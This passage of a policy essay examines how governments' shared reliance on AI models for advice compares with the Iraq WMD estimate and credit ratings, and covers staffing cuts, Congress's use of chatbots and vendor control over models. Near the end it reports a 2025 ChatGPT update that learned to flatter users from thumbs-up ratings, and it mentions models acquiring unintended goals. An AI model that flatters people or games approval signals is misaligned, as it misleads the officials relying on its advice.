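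People disagree about how much of the crisis to blame on the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", but four of its members dissented from the report (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). In a statement in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, the ratings industry argued that the downgrades reflected a collapse in credit quality and didn't cause it. That may be true, but it still means the original grades were badly wrong.

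Having three credit rating agencies gave little protection. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings group until 2005, told the Senate that Fitch, Moody's and S&P had all failed to assess the new kinds of mortgage properly (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). The agencies also shared a conflict of interest, because they were paid by the companies whose products they rated (Insurance Journal, 2011). AI vendors don't have that particular conflict when the government agency taking the advice is also the customer.

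Governments took a long time to stop relying on credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to remove them from its rules, according to the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies*. Thirteen years later, SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) welcomed rules that were still removing ratings and replacing them with a standard based on credit risk models.

### When shared information does harm

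Both cases involve bad information, but *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that even honest and fairly useful information can do harm if everyone receives it.

Suppose each official has to estimate how many patients a clinic will see next year. She has some information of her own and a briefing that all her colleagues have also read. She wants to be right, but she also wants her estimate to be close to theirs. The briefing is the better guide to what her colleagues will say, so she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Everyone else does the same, so any error in the briefing gets into all the estimates, even if every official reasons well.

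Let *A* be the accuracy of the briefing and *B* the accuracy of her own information, each measured as 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let *m* be the share of her concern that goes to matching colleagues. Then:

weight on the briefing = *A* ÷ [*A* + (1 − *m*)*B*]

If she cares only about being right, *m* is 0 and the briefing gets the weight it deserves. If three-quarters of her concern is with matching, the results are:

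| Accuracy of the briefing compared with her own information | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared error compared with having no briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 32% lower |
| Half | 33% | 67% | The same |
| One-eighth | 11% | 33% | 33% higher |

Morris and Shin emphasized that making a very poor briefing slightly more accurate can increase the harm, because people rely on it more while it is still mostly wrong. They added that people will have less reason to gather private information if it is costly to gather. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found in a broader class of models that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information.

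Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the conditions for harm are unusual. In Morris and Shin's own model, making public information more accurate does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about being right, and if the variance of the public information's error is more than eight times that of their private information. He thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which has far more resources for studying the economy than any private forecaster. He also showed that people are always better off with public information as accurate as their own than with no public information.

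Morris, Shin and Tong's reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the original model assumed public and private errors were unrelated. If a flawed conventional wisdom has influenced both, a more accurate briefing can do worse than a less accurate one whose errors are independent of what people already believe. Svensson thought publishing the better estimate would still help in their example, given sensible numbers.

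Svensson's reply is mostly reassuring about government use of AI. On most subjects, a frontier model is probably at least half as accurate as an official with one afternoon to spare, so the official is likely to be better off using it, even if she cares a great deal about agreeing with her colleagues. The danger is greatest where officials know much more than the model, as the regional manager does about the clinic that closed, or where they already share its mistake. Iraq fits the second case well, since the analysts and the documents they wrote started from the same assumption.

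### How a shared model compares

Readers of the older sources usually knew that others had the same text. Charles Robb, who co-chaired the WMD Commission, said that senior officials read the Daily Brief only to learn what would drive the president's schedule, according to UPI. Investors likewise knew that everyone saw the same AAA rating. A chatbot's summary is worse on this point because it looks as if it was written for one reader, who can't tell that officials in five other agencies have received the same judgement in different words. Consultancies come closest to this, since a client may not know what the firm told another department. One small benefit is that an official who doesn't know her colleagues have the same answer can't give it extra weight in order to match them. But she may take their agreement as independent confirmation, like the minister who hears two agencies warn of an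 invasion.

Because a model fits its answer to the person asking, it serves that person better than a newspaper does, but it makes shared mistakes harder to detect. The official gets advice about her two evaluations, which no newspaper could offer. A model that flatters its users is also less likely to lead them all into the same mistake. However, six summaries that differ in length, tone and emphasis could all omit the same poor result, and an auditor comparing them would find no sentence in common.

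Investigators could examine the Iraq estimate because it was a fixed document. The CIA published a public version in 2002, the White House released an extract in 2003 and the CIA released more in 2004, according to a list by the National Security Archive (2004). The commission could also compare the estimate with the reports behind it and interview the people who wrote it. Credit ratings were harder to examine because, although the grades were public, the law barred the SEC from regulating the models that produced them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. AI advice is currently harder to examine than the estimate because it is spread over thousands of separate conversations across agencies. It could become easier to examine than the estimate if the government kept the prompts and the vendor kept the old version of the model, because testers could then rerun the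 model, which they can't do with a CIA analyst's reasoning from 2002.

A model can also change faster than most older sources. An estimate normally takes several months, and the Daily Brief used information from a known fabricator months after an official notice had exposed him. A vendor that learns of an error can sometimes correct it for every customer within days, which is a clear improvement. But a new error can spread just as fast, leaving people less time to notice it, and a vendor may change a model without telling its users. The mass downgrades of 2007 show that a sudden change in a shared source can be disruptive even when the new judgement is more accurate.

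A shared model's range of subjects is a clearer disadvantage. The Iraq estimate dealt with one country's weapons and the ratings with one kind of risk, yet both did enormous damage. The same model can advise on clinics, contracts and troop movements in one afternoon. Newspapers cover as many subjects, but they rarely draft options for officials, and a consultancy usually sends a different team to each client. Because a model is used so broadly, a general tendency, such as overestimating how likely things are to happen, can affect decisions that have nothing else in common, even though breadth doesn't make any single answer less accurate.

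Responsibility for errors was already weak in some of the older arrangements. The intelligence agencies had to explain themselves to a presidential commission, and afterwards had to check that their sources were reliable before using them in an estimate. The rating agencies were more evasive. In 2008 S&P's chief executive, Deven Sharma, told Congress that people had used ratings "in ways for which they were not designed", according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*. An AI vendor could easily say the same about a policy briefing, and the official who signed it could blame the model. Responsibility for a model's errors is therefore about as weak as it was for ratings, and weaker than for an intelligence estimate.

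### Which differences matter most

The strongest reason to treat a shared model differently is that the sharing is both hidden and spread across almost every subject. Everyone knew that ratings were shared, so a regulator who came to doubt them knew where else to look for problems. A consultancy might give three departments the same bad plan for their computer systems without telling them, but it is unlikely to be misleading diplomats as well. An official who finds a mistake in a model's account of clinic funding has no list of the other briefings affected, and some may be on subjects she would never think to check.

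Shared error is a weaker reason to treat a shared model as different, because it is an old problem. Three rating agencies made the same mistakes without AI, and so did several countries' intelligence services. The measured correlation between models' errors therefore doesn't by itself show that governments are worse off than before. Speed and responsibility matter too, but they depend largely on what vendors and governments choose to do.

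The Iraq case also shows that independent advisers can catch a shared mistake and still fail to correct it. The Energy Department's nuclear experts did their own analysis, reached the right answer about the tubes and got it into the estimate, but a majority that knew less about centrifuges outvoted them. A government that keeps such experts still has to give their objections more weight than a count of agencies would.

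## Whether governments are losing human advisers

The Energy Department could question the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes because it employed people who understood centrifuges. The usual staffing figures count everyone on the payroll, so they can't be used to tell whether governments still have such people. For example, nurses are the largest occupation in the US federal civil service. Losing one is a serious problem for a hospital, but it doesn't change the advice an agency head gets about clinic subsidies.

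### US advisers in the official figures

The federal government had 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, according to *Workforce Changes*, the Office of Personnel Management's official statistics page. Most of the decline came in 2025. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) uses the same agency's data to show that people were leaving at about the usual rate in 2026, though permanent hiring was still about a quarter below normal.

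*The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law* (Hart, 2026) provides the best count of federal workers who might advise the government. Hart, of the Data Foundation, counted workers in 97 occupations that produce or use evidence, including analysts, data specialists and subject experts. Their number fell 16.6%, from 565,021 in January 2025 to 471,293 in August 2026, compared with a 10.7% fall in all other occupations. These jobs made up about a quarter of the workforce but accounted for about a third of the net loss.

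The longer trend is less alarming. Evidence-related jobs had grown quickly before 2025, so the cuts left them only 2.7% below their January 2019 level. The whole workforce was 3.1% below its 2019 level, so these occupations still have about the same share of federal jobs as they did then. The groups are also very broad, and many people in them never brief anyone. OPM's public data don't identify programme evaluators, the people most likely to have written the two clinic evaluations. Hart warns that job counts don't measure an agency's capacity.

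Some narrower groups lost much more:

| Group | Loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All federal civilian employees | 12.1% | January 2025 to August 2026 |
| Evidence-related occupations | 16.6% | January 2025 to August 2026 |
| Physical scientists | 12% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Food and Drug Administration, all staff | 22.1% | September 2024 to August 2026 |
| National Science Foundation, all staff | Over 30% | 2025 |
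| Management analysts at HHS | About 35% | 2025 |

The figures for physical scientists and the National Science Foundation come from APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026), which also reports that science agencies lost the most staff in administration and in programme management and analysis. The FDA figure is from the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. The HHS figure is from Haddad and counts everyone who left, without subtracting new hires. She also found that government lawyers, who are among the few advisers who can tell an agency head that a plan is illegal, are quitting at nearly twice the highest rate seen before 2025.

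Averages can hide the losses that matter most. Suppose each person who reads a briefing independently has an even chance of spotting a serious error. With *k* readers, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5 to the power *k*. Going from six readers to five raises that chance from about 2% to 3%, while going from one reader to none raises it from 50% to 100%. A 16.6% cut could fall almost entirely on offices that still have several readers, or it could leave hundreds of small offices with none. No published figure shows which of these happened.

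Fewer future advisers are also entering government. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* reports steep falls in student trainee posts, and the share of federal staff under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9% between September 2024 and January 2026.

Both human advisers and AI models use numbers from statistical agencies. All 13 federal agencies tracked in the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) have lost staff since January 2025, according to the Data Rescue Project's summary, *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*. Six have lost at least a third of their staff, and two have lost more than two-thirds. The *Midyear Update* cautions that resources alone don't measure the quality of the statistics. If the quality falls, an economist who checks a model's summary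 against official data could repeat the model's mistake, because both would be relying on the same flawed numbers.

### Offices close to the president

OPM's data leave out foreign service officers and much of the intelligence community, so they miss many of the people who advise on war and diplomacy. Cuts to these groups are known mainly from announcements and press reports.

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit that studied long-term military competition and had no programmes of its own to defend. In the same order he asked for a plan to rebuild it. In May the White House put on leave more than 100 members of the National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. In July the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people in the United States, including about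 250 foreign service officers.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies, shrank in stages. In June 2026 its acting director, Bill Pulte, fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). The cuts then reached a senior official in a coordination role (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). By late July Pulte had announced a 30% staff reduction and a fifth round of terminations, without saying how many people that round affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

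Jay Clayton, who took over the office in August, is now undoing some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he wants to return the office to its "traditional" work of coordinating the agencies. By November he was asking some former staff to come back, mainly people on loan from other agencies, according to *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026).

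An analyst whom ODNI sends back to the CIA still works for the government and may be just as productive there, so this kind of cut destroys less expertise than one would expect from its size. But it does weaken the office where people compare the agencies' views. If two agencies warn of an invasion, someone at ODNI would be expected to ask whether both warnings came from the same AI model.

Advisers also need to be able to disagree safely. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates. The council had recently contradicted the White House's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, analysts elsewhere could easily conclude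 that dissent was risky, and that change wouldn't show up in a headcount.

### Outside committees

Many agencies also take advice from committees of outside experts, who don't depend on the agency for a salary. The government disbanded one of these, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Data Users Advisory Committee, whose technical experts had met regularly with the bureau's staff, according to Equitable Growth's *Federal data is under attack, but data users can work together*.

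Other committees continued with new members, a change that a count of committees would miss. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and named eight replacements within days. He complained that the previous administration had appointed all 17. His worry about independence is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to a panel that one secretary picked in a week.

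### Britain

The British government has planned cuts to its civil service, though the service is much larger than it was a decade ago. In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told departments to cut their running costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and said around 10,000 jobs could be lost. These budgets pay for policy advice as well as human resources and office management. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments, announced that it would shed 2,100 posts, about 900 of which would move to other departments.

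Departments can cut running costs without losing advice if they spend less on travel and consultants. Between 2016 and 2025 the British civil service grew by about a third and the number of policy staff roughly doubled, partly because leaving the European Union gave Whitehall work that Brussels used to do. Even after a 15% cut, Britain would have far more policy staff than in 2016. The case for alarm in Britain therefore depends mostly on what may happen next, and particularly on which posts departments cut, because analysts who can check a model's work are much scarcer than general policy officials.

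### Whether AI had anything to do with it

AI may have caused the cuts, governments may have turned to AI to cope with them, or the cuts and the adoption of AI may simply have happened at the same time. People tend to confuse these explanations.

There is little evidence that AI caused the American cuts. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) attributes them to presidential directives. OPM lists a hiring freeze, early retirement incentives, layoffs and the Deferred Resignation Program, which paid staff for several months if they agreed to leave. It doesn't mention AI. President Trump said he was shrinking ODNI because it was "unnecessary and or too big" and employed people who shouldn't be there, according to Lynch's *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (2026).

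The staff cuts also began before the AI rollout. The administration made its first resignation offer in January 2025, and HHS sent out its main layoff notices on 1 April. The OneGov deals and USAi came in August, and HHS staff got ChatGPT in the autumn. Many people who accepted the offer left the payroll only later in the year, so a chart of monthly departures can make the cuts and the AI rollout seem more closely connected than they were.

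Hiring in 2026 also suggests that agencies left posts empty because of restrictions that affected many kinds of work, rather than because AI could do the jobs. Haddad found that the government hired just one food inspector between January and August, when it would usually hire nearly 300. AI can't inspect a meat plant in person, so we would expect agencies to have kept recruiting inspectors if AI were the reason for the empty posts.

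AI may still have had an indirect effect. Some of the people behind the cuts were enthusiastic about AI, and expecting it to take over the work may have made it easier to let staff go. AI could also influence which posts agencies refill. Over the next few years, a manager with a chatbot may find it harder to argue for refilling an analyst's post than an inspector's. Agencies have refilled about 20,600 of the jobs vacated under the resignation programme, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM disputed the analysis, saying that about 85% of those who left were not replaced. The two figures are compatible, since 20,600 is about 15% of the 141,084 people who took the offer.

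There is better evidence that officials are using AI to cope with the cuts. HHS has run AI pilots meant to address staff shortages. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

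Rojas was talking about running and securing computer networks. He would let an AI agent work without a person only if it had minimal privileges and the department had analysed its networks and kept monitoring them. His remark is good evidence that one experienced official thinks cuts have made human checking no longer feasible in his field, but not that USDA has stopped checking policy briefings or that the department agrees with him. An adviser at the border agency, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

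The safeguards he described would also do little for advice. Preventing an agent from deleting files limits the damage it can do on a network, but the agent needs no privileges to mislead a reader with a summary that leaves out the worse clinic evaluation. If officials applied his reasoning to briefings, they would give up the human check with no similar safeguard to replace it.

Time saved by AI at the State Department doesn't replace someone who has followed one country for ten years, though the totals could make the idea of replacement tempting. One of the department's officials told the same conference that StateChat saves people about two hours a week on average. If that held for all 62,000 employees the tool has reached, it would free as much time as 3,100 full-time staff work, which is more than the nearly 3,000 people in the United States the department planned in 2025 to shed. But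 many of the 62,000 probably use the tool little, and the hours saved are spread across thousands of employees.

From the start, British ministers made AI part of their argument for a smaller state, whereas in Washington AI mostly arrived after the cuts. In March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Even so, Britain's main reason for cutting running costs was to save money.

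Why advisers leave matters less for the quality of advice than for the remedy. An economist who has left can't check the clinics briefing, whether AI replaced her or she retired early. If AI had replaced advisers, governments might reconsider how they use it, but better rules on AI won't bring back advisers who left because a president decided to shrink the workforce.

### Reasons to think less has been lost

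Everyone on a large staff can make the same mistake, as the American intelligence agencies did over Iraq. The calculation with six readers is much too optimistic if they all trained at the same schools and report to the same boss. A few analysts with real freedom to disagree may be more useful than a large staff.

Some of the cuts also removed unneeded work. A source told CBS News that the people who left ODNI in June had either no tasks or outdated ones, and Pulte described those in a later round as "redundant, or non-critical", according to The Straits Times' *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions* (2026). Clayton, who is trying to get some staff back, has himself closed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files. After growing for twenty years, the office probably contained some duplication.

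This defence is weaker for the government as a whole, because most of those who left chose to go, and nobody first worked out whose jobs were redundant. Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026), in *‘Dumbsizing’*, argue that many of these resignations were in effect coerced, since staff who declined the offer knew they might be fired later. They are strong critics of the cuts, but another of their points doesn't depend on that. A general offer to leave appeals most to people who can easily find another job, and they are often the ones an agency would most like to keep.

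The most hopeful argument is that AI lets the remaining analysts do harder work. Haddad, for example, goes through OPM's monthly data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and has found problems that don't show in the headline totals. Without it, that work might have needed a small team. An official at the National Institutes of Health said that AI helps its researchers find out within days, instead of months, that an idea doesn't work. If an economist has time to read both clinic evaluations in the morning because a model has dealt with her correspondence, she can check the briefing better than before.

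This works only if staff use the time they save for checking. An office that has lost a third of its analysts may well use that time to do the work of those who left.

### What would show that checking has declined

Staff numbers are only indirect evidence, since the remaining officials may check more carefully or hardly at all. A government could test the checking directly by putting a known error into each of a sample of draft briefings, seeing whether the normal review catches it, and withdrawing the drafts before anyone acts on them. It could then compare offices that lost many analysts with offices that lost few. By the formula used for the biased contract memos, about 80 drafts from each group would be enough to detect a difference between catching 80% of errors and catching 60%. If both groups caught the same share, the worry about lost advisers would look exaggerated.

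Departments could also use existing records to count how often reviewers send a paper back over its substance, or how many briefings reach senior officials without anyone having opened the original documents. Changes in these numbers since 2024 would be informative, but fewer corrections could mean either weaker review or better drafts, and the planted errors would help distinguish the two. A 2019 law already requires American agencies to assess their capacity to produce evidence, and they could include such tests in those assessments.

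Outsiders, including congressional staff, may find it harder to track even basic federal workforce numbers. OPM's Workforce Policy and Innovation office shrank by 45% between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, according to GAO. Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* that OPM took two public workforce dashboards offline at the start of December 2026. The agency called this a precaution while it reviewed the underlying data and how accessible they were.

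## Expertise in the US Congress since 1995

Congress has its own staff and doesn't answer to the president, so it could catch mistakes that federal agencies miss. But it closed its main source of advice on technology in 1995, long before the recent cuts in the executive branch. Its record since then is some evidence of whether governments replace the expertise they give up.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

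Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to identify the possible benefits and harms of new technologies early. Before then, Congress depended heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

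A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, governed OTA, and the two chambers took turns chairing it. This should have made it hard for either party to order studies that suited it or suppress any it disliked.

Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior member of the minority party. The board or OTA's director could also start one. Staff defined the question and collected evidence with help from contractors and expert workshops. The law required executive agencies to hand over any information OTA asked for. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes the full assessments as peer-reviewed, with several policy options in each. OTA didn't recommend any one option. If a committee had asked whether video appointments could replace rural clinics, OTA would have estimated what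 each option would do and left the choice to the members.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade, though it also used many contractors. OTA produced about 750 publications over 23 years, including background papers and case studies as well as full assessments.

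### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about one of every 70,000 dollars the federal government spent that year, so closing it was a mostly symbolic saving.

The critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated other bodies' work. They said the Government Accountability Office (then called the General Accounting Office), the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the National Academies or universities could assess technology if Congress asked. The complaint was old and came from both parties. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, said that his colleagues' recurring questions had made him doubt the need for it.

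Critics also called the reports expensive, found bias in some of them, and thought the office served only a small circle of members. They said its studies took too long for the pace of legislation. This was a serious objection, because a study that arrived after a vote couldn't inform it. But some of the delay came from consulting outside experts, which was also one reason to trust the studies.

### What remained

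The bodies that were supposed to take over OTA's work were shrinking too. In 1995 the House cut its committee staff, who prepare hearings and help write bills, by about a third. GAO's staff fell from more than 5,000 in the early 1990s to about 3,300 by the end of the decade, and is about 3,000 today (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). CRS, which researches questions for members and committees, shrank from more than 700 employees in the mid-1990s to about 600 by the late 2010s.

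Congress first told GAO to build up its technology assessments in 2002, seven years after OTA lost its funding. GAO produced 16 of them by the end of 2019, about one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications of all kinds a year. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, about the same as OTA's old staff limit.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget adjusted for inflation, but the final spending act included no money for it.

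GAO's growing role made reviving OTA harder to justify. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the science advice available to lawmakers, and the academy reported in October 2019, in the middle of the budget process. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office for a science adviser. It didn't evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* says that some people, particularly conservatives, still doubted that OTA's model worked and remembered its political baggage.

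OTA's history therefore only partly supports the claim that lost expertise goes unreplaced. Congress replaced some of it, but took 24 years to create another dedicated team. Others did take on the work, as OTA's critics had said they would, but only after Congress paid them to. The publication figures exaggerate the gap because they count many short OTA papers and leave out CRS's work on science. The 2019 study also found that some of the remaining gaps were small. These figures do not measure whether Congress made worse decisions without OTA.

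The comparison with the recent cuts in federal agencies is also imperfect. An agency that loses some of its economists can hire others into the same jobs, whereas Congress would have had to rebuild a whole institution. But Congress knew in advance which expertise it was giving up, while an agency that offers everyone money to leave finds out only after they have gone.

### Chatbots in Congress

By August 2026 both chambers had cleared Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House had also cleared Claude. The Senate first allowed chatbots in 2023, but only for research and evaluation or for data that wasn't sensitive. In March 2026 it approved those three for official Senate data. According to 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, every Senate employee gets Copilot and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Copilot runs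 largely on OpenAI's models, so staff who choose ChatGPT get most of their AI advice from one company.

The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half were in use by the following August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff use chatbots to write speeches and press releases, sort constituents' letters and draft amendments. One aide pasted Claude's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill.

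Some of these uses are advisory. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert, though he accepts that it may be wrong. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions for them. The 2019 study had found a "modest gap" in this area, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that people interviewed for the study wanted a standing list of experts. A chatbot can produce such a list in seconds. But if several committees ask the same model, they may well hear from the same well-known people, and are unlikely to hear from a regional manager who knows that a clinic has closed.

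House rules forbid staff to put constituents' details into a chatbot or use one to finalise legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to reporters didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber enforcing its rules. In practice each office decides for itself. A former House aide called his office's approach a "free-for-all". Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take training, may not use AI for final products such as floor speeches, and face unannounced checks.

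Outsiders can't easily compare Congress's arrangements with those of the agencies, because neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. FedScoop also couldn't tell from the Senate's notice whether Congress was getting deals similar to Anthropic's $1 offer in 2025, which covered all three branches of government.

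### Whether Congress uses the same models as the agencies

For the most part it does. Every company whose models Congress has cleared also supplies them to agencies through USAi, GSA's shared platform:

| Model maker | House | Senate | USAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |

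WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the Senate left out Claude while Anthropic was in dispute with the Trump administration. The memo contains no reason for the omission. If the dispute was the reason, a company's conflict with the executive branch affected which advice the legislature could get.

People familiar with the House's operations said it had adopted AI quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch. One of them told reporters that Congress can't oversee agencies effectively if its working methods fall behind theirs. This is a good argument about speed, because when an agency sends 900 pages the night before a hearing, a staffer with a chatbot can find far more to ask about than one without.

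If the agency wrote the pages with the same model the staffer uses to check them, the check isn't independent, however fast it is. Reading the evidence behind the pages would help more, but the staffer has to know that the evidence exists and be able to get it from the agency.

Congress has some protection that an agency lacks. The minority party's staff want to find fault with the administration, so they will ask a model for different things than the agency did. Members also hear directly from constituents, some of whom will know that their clinic has closed. Constituents' letters offer less protection if a chatbot sorts them and nobody reads the unusual ones.

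Bartlett's 1963 complaint applies again when the subject is AI. A staffer who asks ChatGPT how Congress should regulate AI is consulting a product of one of the companies Congress would regulate. The answer may be fair, but the staffer would need another source to know that.

### The dispute over who runs GAO

GAO is the closest thing Congress has to a replacement for OTA, and unlike a chatbot, it can demand records that an agency hasn't published. Its value depends on its willingness to report what it finds. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and the post has been vacant since 30 December 2025.

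On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to be comptroller general, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved. The budget office rejects those findings, and its director, Russell Vought, has called GAO "hyper partisan". The comptroller general can also sue the administration over withheld funds. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that only GAO may have standing to do so.

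Under a 1980 law, ten congressional leaders from both parties recommend candidates for comptroller general to the president. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) found no sign that this group ever met. Members said they had less than 24 hours to propose names. There had been time for a proper search, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) had urged Republican senators to start in January.

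At his Senate hearing on 19 November, Ueland said "I'm not here as a plant" and that he had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). He also acknowledged that he hadn't read the GAO decisions on withheld funds that the committee's senior Democrat had sent him, because he didn't want to prejudge them. A nominee can reasonably decline to say how he would rule, but reading GAO's published decisions wouldn't have committed him to anything.

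Republicans still disagreed about Ueland after the hearing. John Curtis of Utah decided to support him after getting assurances about GAO's independence. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "I just can't imagine that he could withstand the pressure" from the people who had put him there, as Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) reported. The committee approved the nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Democrat opposed. But Tillis blocked it from a group vote on many nominees, and Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*, reported on 5 December that Republican leaders had left Ueland out. He could still get a separate vote, but there is little time before Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan search, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s pick to run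 GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*.

Moving OTA's work to GAO has made this appointment more important. OTA answered to a board on which neither party had a majority, while GAO's technology team answers to the comptroller general alone. A long term protects the comptroller general from a president who dislikes a finding, but it would also keep a partisan choice in office until 2041. A comptroller general can't easily make 3,000 auditors change their conclusions, but can discourage them from starting awkward investigations, including into how agencies check the advice they get from AI. Committees could ask a chatbot how agencies do this, but it would have only the documents that the agencies chose to release.

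## Who can change what the model tells officials

A comptroller general would struggle to change what 3,000 auditors write. A few people at an AI company can change what a model tells every office that uses it, sometimes within hours, and governments can put pressure on those people. There are four main levers:

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Would officials notice? | What government hosting changes |
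|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and updates | The vendor | Months to train a model, hours to swap one | Only a large change | Officials can test a new version before it goes live |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the chat service | Minutes | Only a clumsy change | The agency can write its own |
| Usage policy | The vendor, through a contract | Overnight for ordinary customers, months for one that negotiates | Yes, if the model refuses a request | The vendor may be unable to enforce it |
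| Access | The vendor, the cloud host, the platform or a government | Hours or days | At once | The vendor can't switch off a copy it doesn't control, but the government can |

Advice can also go wrong without anyone pulling a lever, as when a model picks up goals its developers never intended.

### Training and model updates

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they typed, including bad ideas. On 27 April OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

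OpenAI's checks hadn't stopped the release of an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The public noticed the problem within days because it was so obvious. If the update had made ChatGPT two percentage points more likely to recommend renewing a supplier's contract, probably nobody would have noticed.

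The update changed ChatGPT but not the dated versions of GPT-4o that developers build into their own software. A government tool fixed to a dated version, as Britain's Parlex was, should have kept its old behaviour. An official who used ChatGPT on her own phone that weekend would have got the flattering version.

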